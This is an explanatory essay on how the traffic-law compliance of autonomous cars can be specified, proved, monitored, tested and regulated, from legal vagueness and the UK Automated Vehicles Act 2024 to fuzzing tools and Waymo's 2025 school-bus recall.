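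Prakken found similar phrases in the Dutch traffic regulations. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", avoid "unnecessary noise" and stop for a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible". Even a rule that gives distances in feet can be interpreted in different ways. When teams at the robotaxi developer Motional and the software company Kontrol separately formalised Nevada's rule on turn signals, only Motional added a maximum signalling distance, which it took from other sources.

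Some legal standards for drivers come from liability law rather than traffic rules. Under Dutch civil law, the owner of a motor vehicle that hits a pedestrian or cyclist is liable unless the owner can prove force majeure. Courts seldom accept this defence, and a pedestrian suddenly crossing the road is not unusual enough to qualify. If the pedestrian is under 14, the owner escapes liability only if the child was reckless almost to the point of intent. If a child stepped out too late for a car to stop, a Dutch court would almost certainly hold the car's owner liable, even if the car broke no traffic rule and was not responsible under RSS. Prakken concludes that, under these liability rules, drivers should anticipate other people's mistakes, which one could not learn from a list of offences.

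Sartor and Wyner point out in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that the "must" rules in the British Highway Code restate legal duties, while its "should" rules describe good driving. The "should" rules fall between law and advice. A driver who breaks one by failing to give way to a pedestrian waiting to cross a side road normally faces no direct penalty. But if the pedestrian is hurt, a court may use the breach as evidence that the driver was careless. A developer who encodes only the "must" rules therefore leaves out part of what courts consider, but encoding every "should" as a "must" makes the car stricter than the law.

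### Exceptions, conflicts and changes

Written rules also have unwritten exceptions. Prakken gives the example of a driver who safely passes a red light to get a wounded person to hospital. Dutch law allows this under a general principle that people may break a criminal provision when necessary to protect a legitimate interest. French law states its exception explicitly, but the wording is just as open to interpretation. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) quotes a French rule that vehicles must stay on the roadway "except in case of absolute emergency". The car would still have to determine what counts as an absolute emergency, even if a programmer copied that phrase into its software.

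Provisions can also conflict. Nevada requires drivers outside business and residential districts to signal for at least 300 feet before a turn, but forbids them to travel more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. If the signalling distance is counted only within that lane, a driver can't obey both rules. The Dutch code resolves most conflicts by specifying which rule prevails: traffic lights override priority signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and the lowest of several speed limits applies. But in 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court had to settle a question the code had left open, ruling that drivers making a special manoeuvre, such as pulling out of an entrance way, must give way regardless of the other priority rules.

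Much of the law is also local. In Britain, local authorities set speed limits, bus lanes and parking bays through traffic regulation orders. According to the *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to Britain's new law on automated vehicles, authorities have traditionally kept these orders on paper or in separate systems, in formats that differ between authorities. The new law lets ministers require authorities to supply the information in a standard electronic form. National rules change too, and according to the notes, manufacturers are expected to issue software updates when they do. Until a car receives the update, it may break the law by driving in a way that used to be legal.

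A police officer's order creates a legal duty on the spot. The Dutch traffic code forbids drivers to block a junction, but an officer can order a driver to stop in the middle of one, and the order takes priority. Engineers can encode the general duty to obey officers, but they can't encode in advance what an officer will order.

Prakken nevertheless considers traffic law easier to formalise than most law. Drivers have to coordinate in seconds, so the rules are mostly concrete. The Dutch code is fairly short, rarely changes and hardly ever refers to a driver's state of mind. He counts only three genuinely open-ended provisions in the two main Dutch traffic laws, and most driving never raises a difficult legal question.

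The specification is still incomplete because one of the three open provisions, Article 5, bans causing danger or impeding traffic. Prakken reads this article as making an implicit exception to every specific rule when following the rule would cause danger or obstruct traffic, so its vague terms qualify even the precisely worded rules. For example, "stop at a red light" means "stop at a red light, unless stopping would cause danger".

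### Three ways to build a law-abiding car

Prakken compared three approaches to designing a car that complies with the law.

With *regimentation*, engineers design the car so that it cannot behave unlawfully, and check the design against a model of the law before the car drives. This is the usual approach for simpler machines. Prakken thinks it has limited value for cars, because nobody can predict everything a car will meet on an open road or how the car will respond.

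With *reasoning*, the car stores a formal version of the law and works out what is lawful as it drives. Prakken found existing logic well suited to written exceptions and priorities. For example, Dutch drivers must keep right except in a motorway traffic jam, and an officer's instructions override both rules. A program can combine these into one rule with two exceptions. But the logic can't account for an exception that nobody has written down, or determine whether a manoeuvre "causes danger". Researchers have built programs that argue from past court cases, but mainly to help lawyers on opposing sides. Prakken found the Dutch accident cases too few and too inconsistent to give a car reliable instructions.

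With *training*, the car learns lawful behaviour from examples. This does not guarantee lawful behaviour, so developers have to test the car. Nobody can read the rules inside a trained network, but Prakken considers this less of a problem than it may seem, because a car mainly has to obey the law rather than justify its behaviour to a judge, and a log of its internal actions may be enough for investigators.

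He argues that all three approaches need a formal statement of the law, since even the developers of a trained car need something to check it against, but he doesn't say which approach is best. For the vague terms, he favours standards that government and industry would write together, perhaps with help from insurers. Developers would then know that certain behaviour is acceptable, which would make it much easier to stay well inside the law.

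Part of Prakken's study is out of date. It cites a 2014 report that Google's car detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels and so could not recognise a police officer waving at it to stop. Cars now recognise far more, but better perception doesn't help with the law's vague terms, because the court decisions that would settle their meaning still don't exist.

### Programs that reason about breaking the law

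More recent research has mostly developed the reasoning approach. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system that keeps the traffic rules separate from the car's own software and advises that software, so it can work with a car whose maker keeps the code secret.

Sartor and Wyner use a similar division for the Highway Code. A learned driving model proposes an action, such as entering a junction, and a logic program checks whether the action is permitted. They distinguish three things that a simple list of rules would run together:

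- A *hard constraint* is a rule the car must normally keep, such as stopping at a stop sign.
- An *explicit exception* is one that the law itself states, such as special rules for emergency vehicles.
- A *reason for violating* is a circumstance that may excuse a breach, such as moving past a red light to make room for an ambulance.

If an explicit exception applies, there was no offence, whereas a reason for violating a rule still leaves a breach for someone to judge later. Sartor and Wyner accept that nobody can list all such reasons, so they let their car supply its own justification while driving. A "validator", acting as a police officer or judge, then decides whether to impose a penalty.

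Their code doesn't yet maintain this distinction. As printed, a car is exempt from the stop-sign rule if it has *any* justification, and their examples of justifications include being short of time. Another part of the program gives each car a stock of points and lets it break a rule if it has enough points left to pay the penalty. Each breach also makes the car less willing to break rules:

new willingness = old willingness × (1 − penalty / points left)

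If a car has 12 points and an action risks a 3-point penalty, the car's willingness to take that action falls by a quarter. This may be a fair model of some human drivers, but it treats the law as a list of penalties to weigh. Sartor and Wyner describe this part of their work as a proof of concept.

An earlier version, in the 2025 *Mind the Gaps*, shows why a camera can't establish whether a car broke the law. Its simulated roadside monitors detect the colour of the light and a vehicle's speed, so they record only a "potential violation". The validator then runs the traffic rules again with more information about the vehicle. It excuses an ambulance that crossed on red but penalises an ordinary car that did the same. However, it can excuse only what the written rules already permit, while a court can accept an excuse nobody has thought of before.

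### Facts that the car has to estimate

All of these programs reason from statements such as "the traffic light is red". The law applies to the actual light, but the car has only its estimate of the colour. Some legally relevant facts are also much harder to recognise than a red light. Dutch drivers must not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession, and in Nevada, how far ahead a driver must signal depends on whether the road is in a business or residential district.

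Small errors add up when several facts matter at once. Suppose that the legality of a turn depends on five facts: the colour of the light, the car's lane, whether a sign bans the turn, whether anyone is on the crossing and whether an officer is directing traffic. If the car gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

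About one turn in 200 would then rest on at least one mistaken fact, although many of those mistakes would make no difference.

Engineers can respond by proving that the car complies *if* its information is correct, and separately measuring how often the information is wrong. Sartor and Wyner in effect do the first half, since they assume that the sensors can be trusted. This division is sensible, but the proof doesn't cover lights that the car fails to detect. Autoware's traffic-light module lets the car pass such lights, so it can follow its own instructions perfectly and still let the car run a red light.

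The law also makes some allowance for honest mistakes. When a British court decides whether someone drove carelessly, it considers what a careful driver could be expected to notice, so not every error of perception is an offence. Lidar can detect a pedestrian in the dark whom a careful person would miss, and the courts have yet to decide whether to judge an automated car by what the person would have seen or by what the lidar could detect. Offences such as speeding and running a red light make little or no allowance for honest mistakes.

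### Judgement after the event

Engineers and officials can disagree about whether a manoeuvre is legal even when they agree on the facts. In 2021 San Francisco and the robotaxi company Cruise disagreed about whether Cruise's cars could lawfully double-park to pick up passengers. Until a court or legislature settles such a question, a tester can't authoritatively mark the manoeuvre as legal or illegal.

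Earlier court decisions may not settle how the law applies to driverless cars. Prakken describes a Dutch case in which a deer ran out of a forest at night and a driver swerved into the left lane and hit another car. The Supreme Court held that the driver could not be expected to accept a real risk of serious injury to himself. That reasoning doesn't apply to an empty robotaxi, which has nobody inside to protect. A court might still excuse the swerve, but it would need a different reason.

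Hart gives a good reason to reject the view that the law is simply whatever courts later decide. He compared a judge to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but it can still be wrong, because the scorer is applying a rule that the players can understand too. If the rule were "the score is whatever the scorer says", it would be a different game. Similarly, a car that drives through a red light into cross traffic has broken the law whether or not anyone prosecutes. The lack of a final judgement therefore matters mainly in the penumbra, since engineers can predict the verdict on clear violations well enough to test for them.

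The argument against full verification is right that engineers can't show the car will comply with all the law everywhere, but they can still verify that it complies with many clear provisions under stated assumptions. Nobody shows full compliance for human drivers either. An examiner watches a learner drive for a while, the state issues a licence, and the police deal with later offences.

### "Safely" and "legally" in British law

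Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes a similar approach. Before a vehicle may drive itself, the Secretary of State must be satisfied that it can do so "safely and legally" in particular places and circumstances. Under section 1, a vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it travels with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

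The second definition replaces a demand for perfect compliance with a limit on risk. If *p* is the probability that the vehicle commits an infraction in a given amount of driving, and *p*\* is the highest acceptable probability, the test is

*p* ≤ *p*\*

Verification then means estimating *p*, largely from statistical tests. Perception errors are one of the things that contribute to *p*. This is a more realistic standard than "never breaks the law", but the Act doesn't give a value for *p*\* or specify whether it applies per mile, per hour or per journey. It also doesn't specify how to compare a minor parking breach with running a red light, although both can count as infractions.

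There is also less guidance on "legally" than on "safely". When judging safety, the minister must have particular regard to a published statement of safety principles, but the Act requires no such statement for legality. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the government's June 2026 consultation on the principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists obeying traffic rules among the behaviours of a careful and competent driver. In December 2025, the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* still included a question about what types of evidence an application should contain. The part of the Act containing these definitions had not come into force by June 2026, and the *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* set out the UK government's aim of having the detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027.

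The legal and safety standards overlap more than their separate definitions suggest. Careless driving is an offence, so a vehicle that drives below the standard of a competent and careful driver is usually acting illegally as well as unsafely. An assessor estimating the risk of infractions therefore has to apply the open-textured standard of due care. However, a car that briefly enters an empty bus lane may break the law without endangering anyone.

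After approval, the Act applies a stricter standard. A single infraction is enough to give the minister the power to suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The minister can also fine the company responsible for the vehicle, order it to prevent similar infractions, or make it compensate road users for loss, inconvenience or even annoyance. Suppose that each vehicle commits one infraction per 100,000 miles, and that a fleet of 1,000 vehicles drives 50,000 miles each in a year:

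1,000 × 50,000 / 100,000 = 500 infractions a year

That rate might be low enough for authorisation, but it would give the minister 500 separate grounds for suspending the authorisation. The Act permits but does not require these sanctions, so much depends on how ministers use their discretion.

Under the Act, an automated vehicle commits an infraction if it does something that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. For offences, section 44 treats this hypothetical person's mental state as unprovable, because software has no guilty mind. Running a red light still counts as an infraction because that offence doesn't depend on what the driver was thinking, but an offence that requires proof of intention presumably doesn't count. Section 44 may also remove some defences. A human driver who mounts the pavement to save a life has a defence based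 on that purpose. Read literally, section 44 prevents anyone from proving the purpose, so an automated car that did the same thing might commit an infraction. A court might well read the section more generously.

Doubtful cases also affect the estimate of *p*. Suppose assessors review a million miles of driving and find 10 clear infractions and 30 incidents whose legality lawyers dispute, such as a car passing a cyclist with arguably too little room. The rate is 10 per million miles if none of the disputed incidents was illegal and 40 if all were. More driving will reduce the random error in both figures, but the second will probably stay about four times the first until someone with authority settles questions such as how much room a cyclist needs.

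## Proving, monitoring and testing that a rule is kept

Estimating how often a car commits infractions requires a way to detect them. For a clear provision such as the red-light rule, engineers have four methods: they can prove in a mathematical model that the planner keeps the rule, monitor the car as it drives, search for violations in a simulator, or check recorded traffic against the rule written as a formula.

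### Formal proof

A proof covers every situation that fits its model, including situations nobody has tested. Consider the simple controller that brakes for a red light. Let *v* be the car's speed, *d* its distance from the stop line and *b* its braking rate. The car has room to stop if

*v*² ≤ 2*bd*

While the car brakes at rate *b*, both sides of this inequality fall by 2*bv* per second. So if the inequality is true when braking starts, it stays true until the car stops or reaches the line. At the line *d* is zero, so *v* must be zero too. The car therefore can't cross the line from any starting speed and distance that satisfy the inequality.

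Real software makes decisions at intervals, and the car may speed up between them. The controller therefore has to brake unless the inequality will still hold at the next decision:

(*v* + *at*)² ≤ 2*b*(*d* − *vt* − ½*at*²)

Here *t* is the interval and *a* is the car's maximum acceleration. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, with *b* = 3 m/s², *a* = 2 m/s² and *t* = 0.1 seconds, the controller must start braking about 34.5 metres from the line.

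The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The software reads the colour correctly, from the light that governs the car's lane.
- The software knows where the stop line is.
- The brakes respond at once and deliver at least 3 m/s².
- The software never takes longer than 0.1 seconds to decide.
- The light turns red while the car still has room to stop.
- The code in the car does what the model describes.
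- The formula expresses the rule that the engineers meant.

If the car brakes 34.5 metres before the line but an icy road allows a deceleration of only 2 m/s², it crosses the line at about 27 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to a car on that road.

Researchers have verified more complicated rules with proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a proof. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Rizaldi and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify rules such as keeping a safe distance. Other researchers use *model checking*, in which a program searches the states a model can reach for one that breaks the formula expressing the rule.

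A planner can also build the rule into its calculations. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that turns a temporal-logic formula into constraints for an optimisation program. Some of the program's variables take only whole numbers, so they can record whether a statement is true at each step. The program returns a path that satisfies the formula, and the steering and speed commands needed to follow it. The guarantee still depends on the car following the path and on the planner having correct information about the road.

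Proofs about neural networks are harder. The same survey reports that exact verification of systems combining neural perception with logical reasoning is NP-hard, so the time required can grow very rapidly with the system's size. Researchers therefore use faster approximations, such as interval bound propagation, which feeds a range of inputs through the network and calculates a range that is sure to contain every output. That range may be far too wide, so the method may fail to verify a network that works. For example, if *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the method can put *x* − *x* anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero.

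Even a successful check of this kind shows only that small changes to an image don't affect the result. Engineers can't prove that a network recognises red lights in general, because nobody has formally defined what a red light looks like to a camera.

### Runtime monitoring

A runtime monitor checks the car as it drives, so its designers don't have to predict every situation. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes one from Chalmers University of Technology and Clausthal University of Technology. A neural network finds the light in the camera image, and lidar measures how far away it is. The monitor compares this distance with the car's stopping distance and with the greatest distance from which the car can cross before yellow ends. The monitor can then let the car continue, make it brake gently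 or, in the dilemma zone, make it brake as hard as possible.

In 100 simulated approaches to a red light, at target speeds of 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the car committed no violations. The monitor reacted in 40 to 65 milliseconds, below the researchers' limit of 100 for safe operation. In 27 other runs, with the light 1 to 85 metres away, the monitor found the right light every time up to 76 metres and never beyond that. Its distance measurements were accurate to within 0.4 metres.

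Aniculaesei and Elhajji consider 76 metres much more than the car needs for braking. This is true at 50 km/h, but the car in the yellow-light example needed 73 metres to stop from 70 km/h and would need 93 metres from 80 km/h.

The monitor made more mistakes with nearby signals. At 20 to 25 metres, it mistakenly treated one or two lights meant for other lanes or directions as the car's own. This rose to two or three between 10 and 20 metres, and three or four under 10 metres. Such a mistake can make a car brake at a green light. It would be worse if the monitor took a neighbouring lane's green light for the car's own, because it would then approve an illegal crossing.

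The experiments were all simulated, on straight roads without rain or fog, and used a manual-control mode in place of the automated driving software. The 100 runs tested the approach to a red light, so they are weak evidence about the yellow-light dilemma that the monitor was designed to solve.

The monitor's printed code also differs from its formulas. One formula applies to a red or yellow light, but the code checks for red or the red-and-yellow phase before green. The dilemma-zone excerpt seems to be reversed. It marks the requirement as met when the car is inside the zone, and a later line triggers emergency braking when the requirement is *not* met. The software the researchers ran may differ from these excerpts. But a proof about the formulas alone would not have exposed either problem, so a proof has to assume that the code matches the model.

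Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, distinguish three kinds of onboard monitor by the information they use:

- A *fact-based* monitor uses only what has already happened. It may be unable to tell whether a car moving right is changing lanes or starting to overtake illegally.
- A *decision-based* monitor also reads the car's plan, so it can warn the planner before a violation.
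- A *prediction-based* monitor adds forecasts of what other road users will do. It can warn earlier, but its verdict changes whenever the forecasts do.

Yu and colleagues chose a decision-based monitor for Chinese traffic law. Its warning can still come too late, because it checks only as far ahead as the car plans. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck shortly before a no-overtaking sign. If the car plans only two seconds ahead, each of its plans may be lawful until it no longer has time to finish overtaking or drop back before the sign.

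Some rules also require the monitor to wait. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) turns parts of the British Highway Code into automatic checks that work both in simulation and on the road. When a car crosses into an exit lane, a check can detect whether it had been signalling for the previous five seconds. But when a car starts signalling, the monitor can't yet determine whether it will take the exit.

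Harper and colleagues also explain how such checks could support approval of a vehicle. If the vehicle satisfies every rule expected of human drivers, it behaves comparably to them, so its behaviour should be acceptable, "or at least legal". The weak step is from legal to acceptable because, like RSS, a set of rule checks may not require a car to slow down for a child at the kerb.

### Searching for violations in a simulator

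A simulator can create difficult situations, which a monitor can check only when they arise. Search tools, often called *fuzzers*, generate traffic scenes, run the driving software in them, and keep altering the scenes that came closest to a violation.

Sun and colleagues built *LawBreaker* in 2022 to find as many different violations as possible. The tool first splits each formula into the ways of breaking it. For example, a drive can break the formula

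G((*a* or *b*) → *c*)

in two ways. At some moment, either *a* is true and *c* is false, or *b* is true and *c* is false. The Chinese laws that the researchers could test gave 82 possible violations of this kind.

Each search began with 20 random scenes. After running them, the tool used robustness scores to measure how close each drive had come to each violation it had not yet found. It then combined and altered the most promising scenes to make 20 new ones, for example by moving a vehicle, changing its speed or adding fog. After 20 rounds of this, it had run 420 tests.

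Versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Baidu's Apollo software broke 14 laws between them in testing. In some tests, Apollo drove fast through heavy rain or fog. In others, it misjudged its distance from a turning bus while overtaking and hit it. With version 6.0, 96 tests ended in accidents, compared with 77 for version 5.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a deep-learning component in the newer version, which drove more aggressively.

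The search itself helped less than these results suggest. In one set of scenes with Apollo 6.0, it found an average of 25 of the 82 violations, while the same number of random tests found about 21. In one set with Apollo 5.0, the averages were 24.5 for the search and 23.75 for random tests. Much of the tool's success therefore came from checking traffic law at all, whereas most earlier tools looked only for collisions or near misses.

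Apollo's perception software was still under development, so Sun and colleagues followed Baidu's advice and gave the planner the true positions of other road users. Their tests therefore missed any violation that begins with a sensor failing to detect someone. If a search doesn't find a violation, the violation may be impossible, or the search may have stopped too soon.

Newer tools search faster. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, introduced one called SLaFE. It uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to turn the text of a law into a description of a scene in which a car would break it. The search then scores each scene by

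area where the car could drive but would break the law / total area where the car could drive

If the car could drive on 200 square metres of road, and driving on 50 of them would be illegal, the score is 0.25. The tool raises the score by placing other vehicles where they block the legal options. It also reuses promising scenes for similar laws.

Liu and colleagues gave each tool three hours of computing time per task to make Apollo 7.0 break ten Chinese and American laws. SLaFE made it break all ten, an earlier tool called VioHawk nine, and *LawBreaker* two. SLaFE took 3 minutes 24 seconds to produce a red-light violation, compared with almost 34 minutes for *LawBreaker*. That comparison is biased toward SLaFE, because its time for each law is counted only from when it broke the previous one, which leaves out earlier work that may have helped. When the researchers switched off scene sharing,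 SLaFE's average time rose from 5.1 to 8.6 minutes and it failed on one law.

All these results come from one version of Apollo in a 2021 release of one simulator, so they are weak evidence about cars now in service. When a law was vague, the language model sometimes added irrelevant road users or wrong details. The yellow-light rule in the test lets only cars that have already crossed the stop line continue, so a car too close to the line to stop would count as breaking the rule even if driving on was the safest choice.

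Blocking the lawful options raises the same problem, because a test may leave the car with none. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, use the term *false rejection* for faulting a car that could not have responded properly. They cite a manual review that attributed 151 of 192 accidents generated by a tool called AV-Fuzzer to other vehicles. In another study, other vehicles were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. To avoid false rejection, a tester has to show that the car could have responded properly within its braking and steering limits.

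Tests can also be too easy, which leads to *false acceptance*. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed. It passes the test whether it noticed the light or ignored it. A useful test of the red-light rule has to require the car to do something it would not have done if it had ignored the light.

Industry has been slower to adopt these searches. Practitioners who discussed one such tool for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found it promising, but many of their test scenes came from recorded drives, which their software couldn't freely alter.

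### Replaying recorded traffic

Recorded traffic can test the formula as well as the drivers. For *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle and colleagues replayed recordings of human drivers at a merge in Germany and another on a Chinese highway. They applied formulas based on German law to both:

| Rule | Measured as a share of | Violations, Germany | Violations, China |
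|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns when a lane ends | vehicles | about 1% | over 2% |
| Leave a safe gap behind when changing lanes | lane changes | about 25% | about 25% |
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | driving time | about 8% | about 4% |

These percentages depend on what the researchers divided by. The lane-change rule applies only at the moment a car crosses the lane marking, so its violations were close to zero as a share of all driving time, even though about a quarter of lane changes broke it.

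Such figures could mean that people drive badly or that the formula is wrong. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a rate close to 100 per cent would probably mean an error in the formula, and their replays helped them find errors in how they had defined some terms. A rate of 25 per cent is harder to interpret, because many drivers may cut in too closely or the formula may require a larger gap than a court would.

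As in RSS, the required gap depends on the assumed reaction time. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and can brake equally hard, the formula requires no gap when the driver behind reacts instantly and 20 metres when the driver takes a second. A car following at 15 metres is therefore lawful only if the formula assumes an instant reaction. Esterle and colleagues allowed one second and found many more violations than an earlier study, which they attribute to the reaction time rather than to worse driving.

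The drivers probably deserve much of the blame for safe-distance violations. German law requires enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, and a formula without a reaction time would be too lenient. The drivers are less clearly at fault for breaking the rule that they must overtake at a "substantially higher" speed. The researchers required a difference of 10 km/h, which they took from a German court ruling about trucks and applied to cars. Drivers in the Chinese recording, to whom the ruling never applied, broke this rule much more often than those in the German one.

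Someone has to examine individual violations to tell the two explanations apart. A lawyer could judge whether each one was an offence, and an engineer could check whether the driver behind had to brake. Adjusting the formula until few drivers break it is quicker but circular, because the low violation rate is then no evidence that the formula is right. Yu and colleagues discuss their thresholds in light of recorded driving, which helps to find implausible values. But if enough people follow too closely, tailgating will be classified as lawful under a threshold fitted to their behaviour.

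Replay works less well for testing a new planner, because the recorded vehicles can't react to it. If the planner brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may hit it. A tester would then have to decide whether the planner was at fault or the recording was no longer realistic.

### The test-oracle problem

Every test needs a *test oracle*, a way of deciding whether the car behaved correctly. The most convenient oracle is often the formula that engineers used to build the planner, but then any mistake in the formula is also in the test.

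This could happen with Huang and colleagues' motorway planner. They trained part of it by rewarding high robustness scores on three German traffic rules. One rule forbids driving faster than traffic on the left, and they reasonably omitted some of its exceptions because their recordings contained no ramps. But German law allows cars on an acceleration lane to go faster than the traffic they are about to join. On such a lane, a planner trained on the simplified rule might merge too slowly, and a checker using the same formula would still report perfect compliance.

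Suppose a planner's formula gives the wrong instruction in 10 of 1,000 situations. If engineers write the checker's formula separately, and it misses one in ten of those mistakes, about one wrong action gets through. A checker that uses the planner's own formula lets all 10 through.

The checker can also share the planner's data. *LawBreaker* evaluates Apollo using the same information that Apollo receives, to avoid counting simulator delays against the software. Yu and colleagues' monitor relies on the car's own perception. If the car's camera reports a red light as green, such a monitor will not detect a violation when the car crosses. A roadside camera could catch the error, as could a simulator that records the light's true colour.

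Writing the checker separately helps catch mistakes in the formula. If two teams formalise the same law and their formulas disagree, as Motional's and Kontrol's did over turn signals, at least one team may have misread it. Their formulas may also agree because both teams made the same mistake, especially if they worked from the same commentary or used the same language model.

Even a correct and independent checker would pass the car that entered on green into a jaywalker's path, because the checker tests only the rule. To test the aim, engineers need an oracle that measures danger, such as time to collision, which is the distance between two road users divided by their closing speed. A car 20 metres from a pedestrian and approaching at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. Such measures only estimate risk, as Li and colleagues warn, but they can reveal a dangerous drive that broke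 no rule.

### How many clean encounters are enough?

With a reliable checker, a developer can estimate how often a car breaks a rule. Suppose that the car runs a red light with probability *p* each time it meets one, and that encounters are independent. The chance of no violations in *n* encounters is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95 per cent of the time. Taking logarithms gives

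*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A developer therefore needs about 300,000 encounters without a violation to show with this confidence that a car runs fewer than one red light in 100,000. If the car runs one light during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 474,000 encounters in total. By the same calculation, the Chalmers monitor's 100 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of up to 3 per cent.

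A large fleet can collect this evidence quickly for common situations. If 1,000 cars each meet 40 red lights a day, they will meet 300,000 in about a week. But if a police officer is directing traffic at one red light in 10,000, the same fleet would need about 205 years to meet 300,000 of those lights. Serious crashes are also rare. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating an automated vehicle's safety statistically would take over 11 billion miles.

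The encounters must also be independent. Running an identical simulation 300,000 times is no better than running it once, because the result is always the same. On the road, a fault may depend on the junction, as when the map fails to link a lane to its traffic light. If the 300,000 encounters took place at only 500 junctions, the evidence about such faults comes from 500 cases, and the upper bound is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent of junctions.

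Results from one set of roads may not apply to another. Suppose that only 3,000 of the 300,000 clean encounters happened in heavy rain. The upper bound for rain alone is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If the company then moves to a city where it rains heavily during 20 per cent of encounters, violations in the rain could account for

0.2 × 1/1,000 = 1/5,000

of all encounters there. That is 20 times the rate that the original test seemed to rule out, although the car and its software are the same.

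Testers would need fewer encounters if success in one situation guaranteed success in others. A car that stops for a red light from a short distance, for example, ought to stop from a longer one. Li and colleagues call software with this property *rational*. They call it *determinate* if, whenever it can complete a manoeuvre from the starting point, it can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight openly available driving systems they tested lacked these properties. For those systems, passing a hard test doesn't show that the car would pass an easier one.

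Software updates weaken the evidence further, because a new release can change the effect of an existing rule. The old encounters still count only if the new software would have behaved the same way in them. Engineers can partly check this by running the new release on recorded encounters, but where it behaves differently, they have to simulate how other road users would have reacted. Without these checks, the count starts again at zero. The fleet of 1,000 cars could rebuild its record on red lights in about a week, but would receive many more updates before encountering enough police officers.

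## Rule violations by vehicles in service

In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed the effect of an existing rule. Over the following weeks, some of its robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo explained the fault in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States.

US manufacturers must file a recall report when they decide their vehicles have a safety defect. The remedy for a software defect is usually an update, which the company may have installed before it files the report. These reports are often the best public evidence of why a car broke a rule, because the manufacturer has the car's logs. But they are short and give only the manufacturer's account. NHTSA also publishes documents from its own investigations. The early ones mostly list what people have reported,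 before anyone has established a cause.

The violations in these filings have four kinds of cause, and one violation can have several:

| Cause | Example at a red light | What a fix has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranking | The software detects the red light but puts another rule first. | The priorities |
| Wrong facts | The software classifies the red light as green. | The sensing, maps, predictions or human advice |
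| Missing rule | The light has failed, and no rule covers failed lights. | The set of rules |
| Deliberate departure | The developer lets cars creep across the line on red. | The developer's decision |

### School buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. The bus also swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm. The rule protects children who may cross the road near the bus.

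Waymo had also designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of how the two requirements came into conflict:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software concluded that the car might be obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle.
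3. It gave priority to getting out of the way.
4. The car drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm.

Earlier releases had the same features for avoiding obstruction but did not cause this behaviour. The software started to treat cars waiting for school buses as obstructions only after the August release changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do.

Both the facts and the ranking were at fault. A bus that is loading children isn't trying to leave, so the software was probably wrong whenever it concluded that the car was holding up the bus. A correct ranking would have made that mistake harmless, because the car would have stayed where it was. The wrong ranking had itself done no known harm until the predictions changed, which may be why Waymo hadn't noticed it. Waymo's remedy reversed the ranking, so "wrong ranking" is the fairest label. (The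 report doesn't specify whether the priority came from a written rule, a weight or training.)

Testing each rule separately would not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only when the car had stopped for a school bus and the software also classified the car as an obstruction. The remedy may also create a problem, since a car waiting for a school bus presumably now stays put when an ambulance comes up behind it.

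Waymo's report gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the faulty release, which most cars received in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| 25 September to 14 November | Period in which the cars received 12 citations linked to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
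| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the report |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, which is normal for software because every car with the release has the same fault. Waymo reported no collisions related to the behaviour and said the sensors for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions worked normally while the cars were passing buses. That reduced the danger but didn't remove it. In one incident recorded by Austin's school district, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

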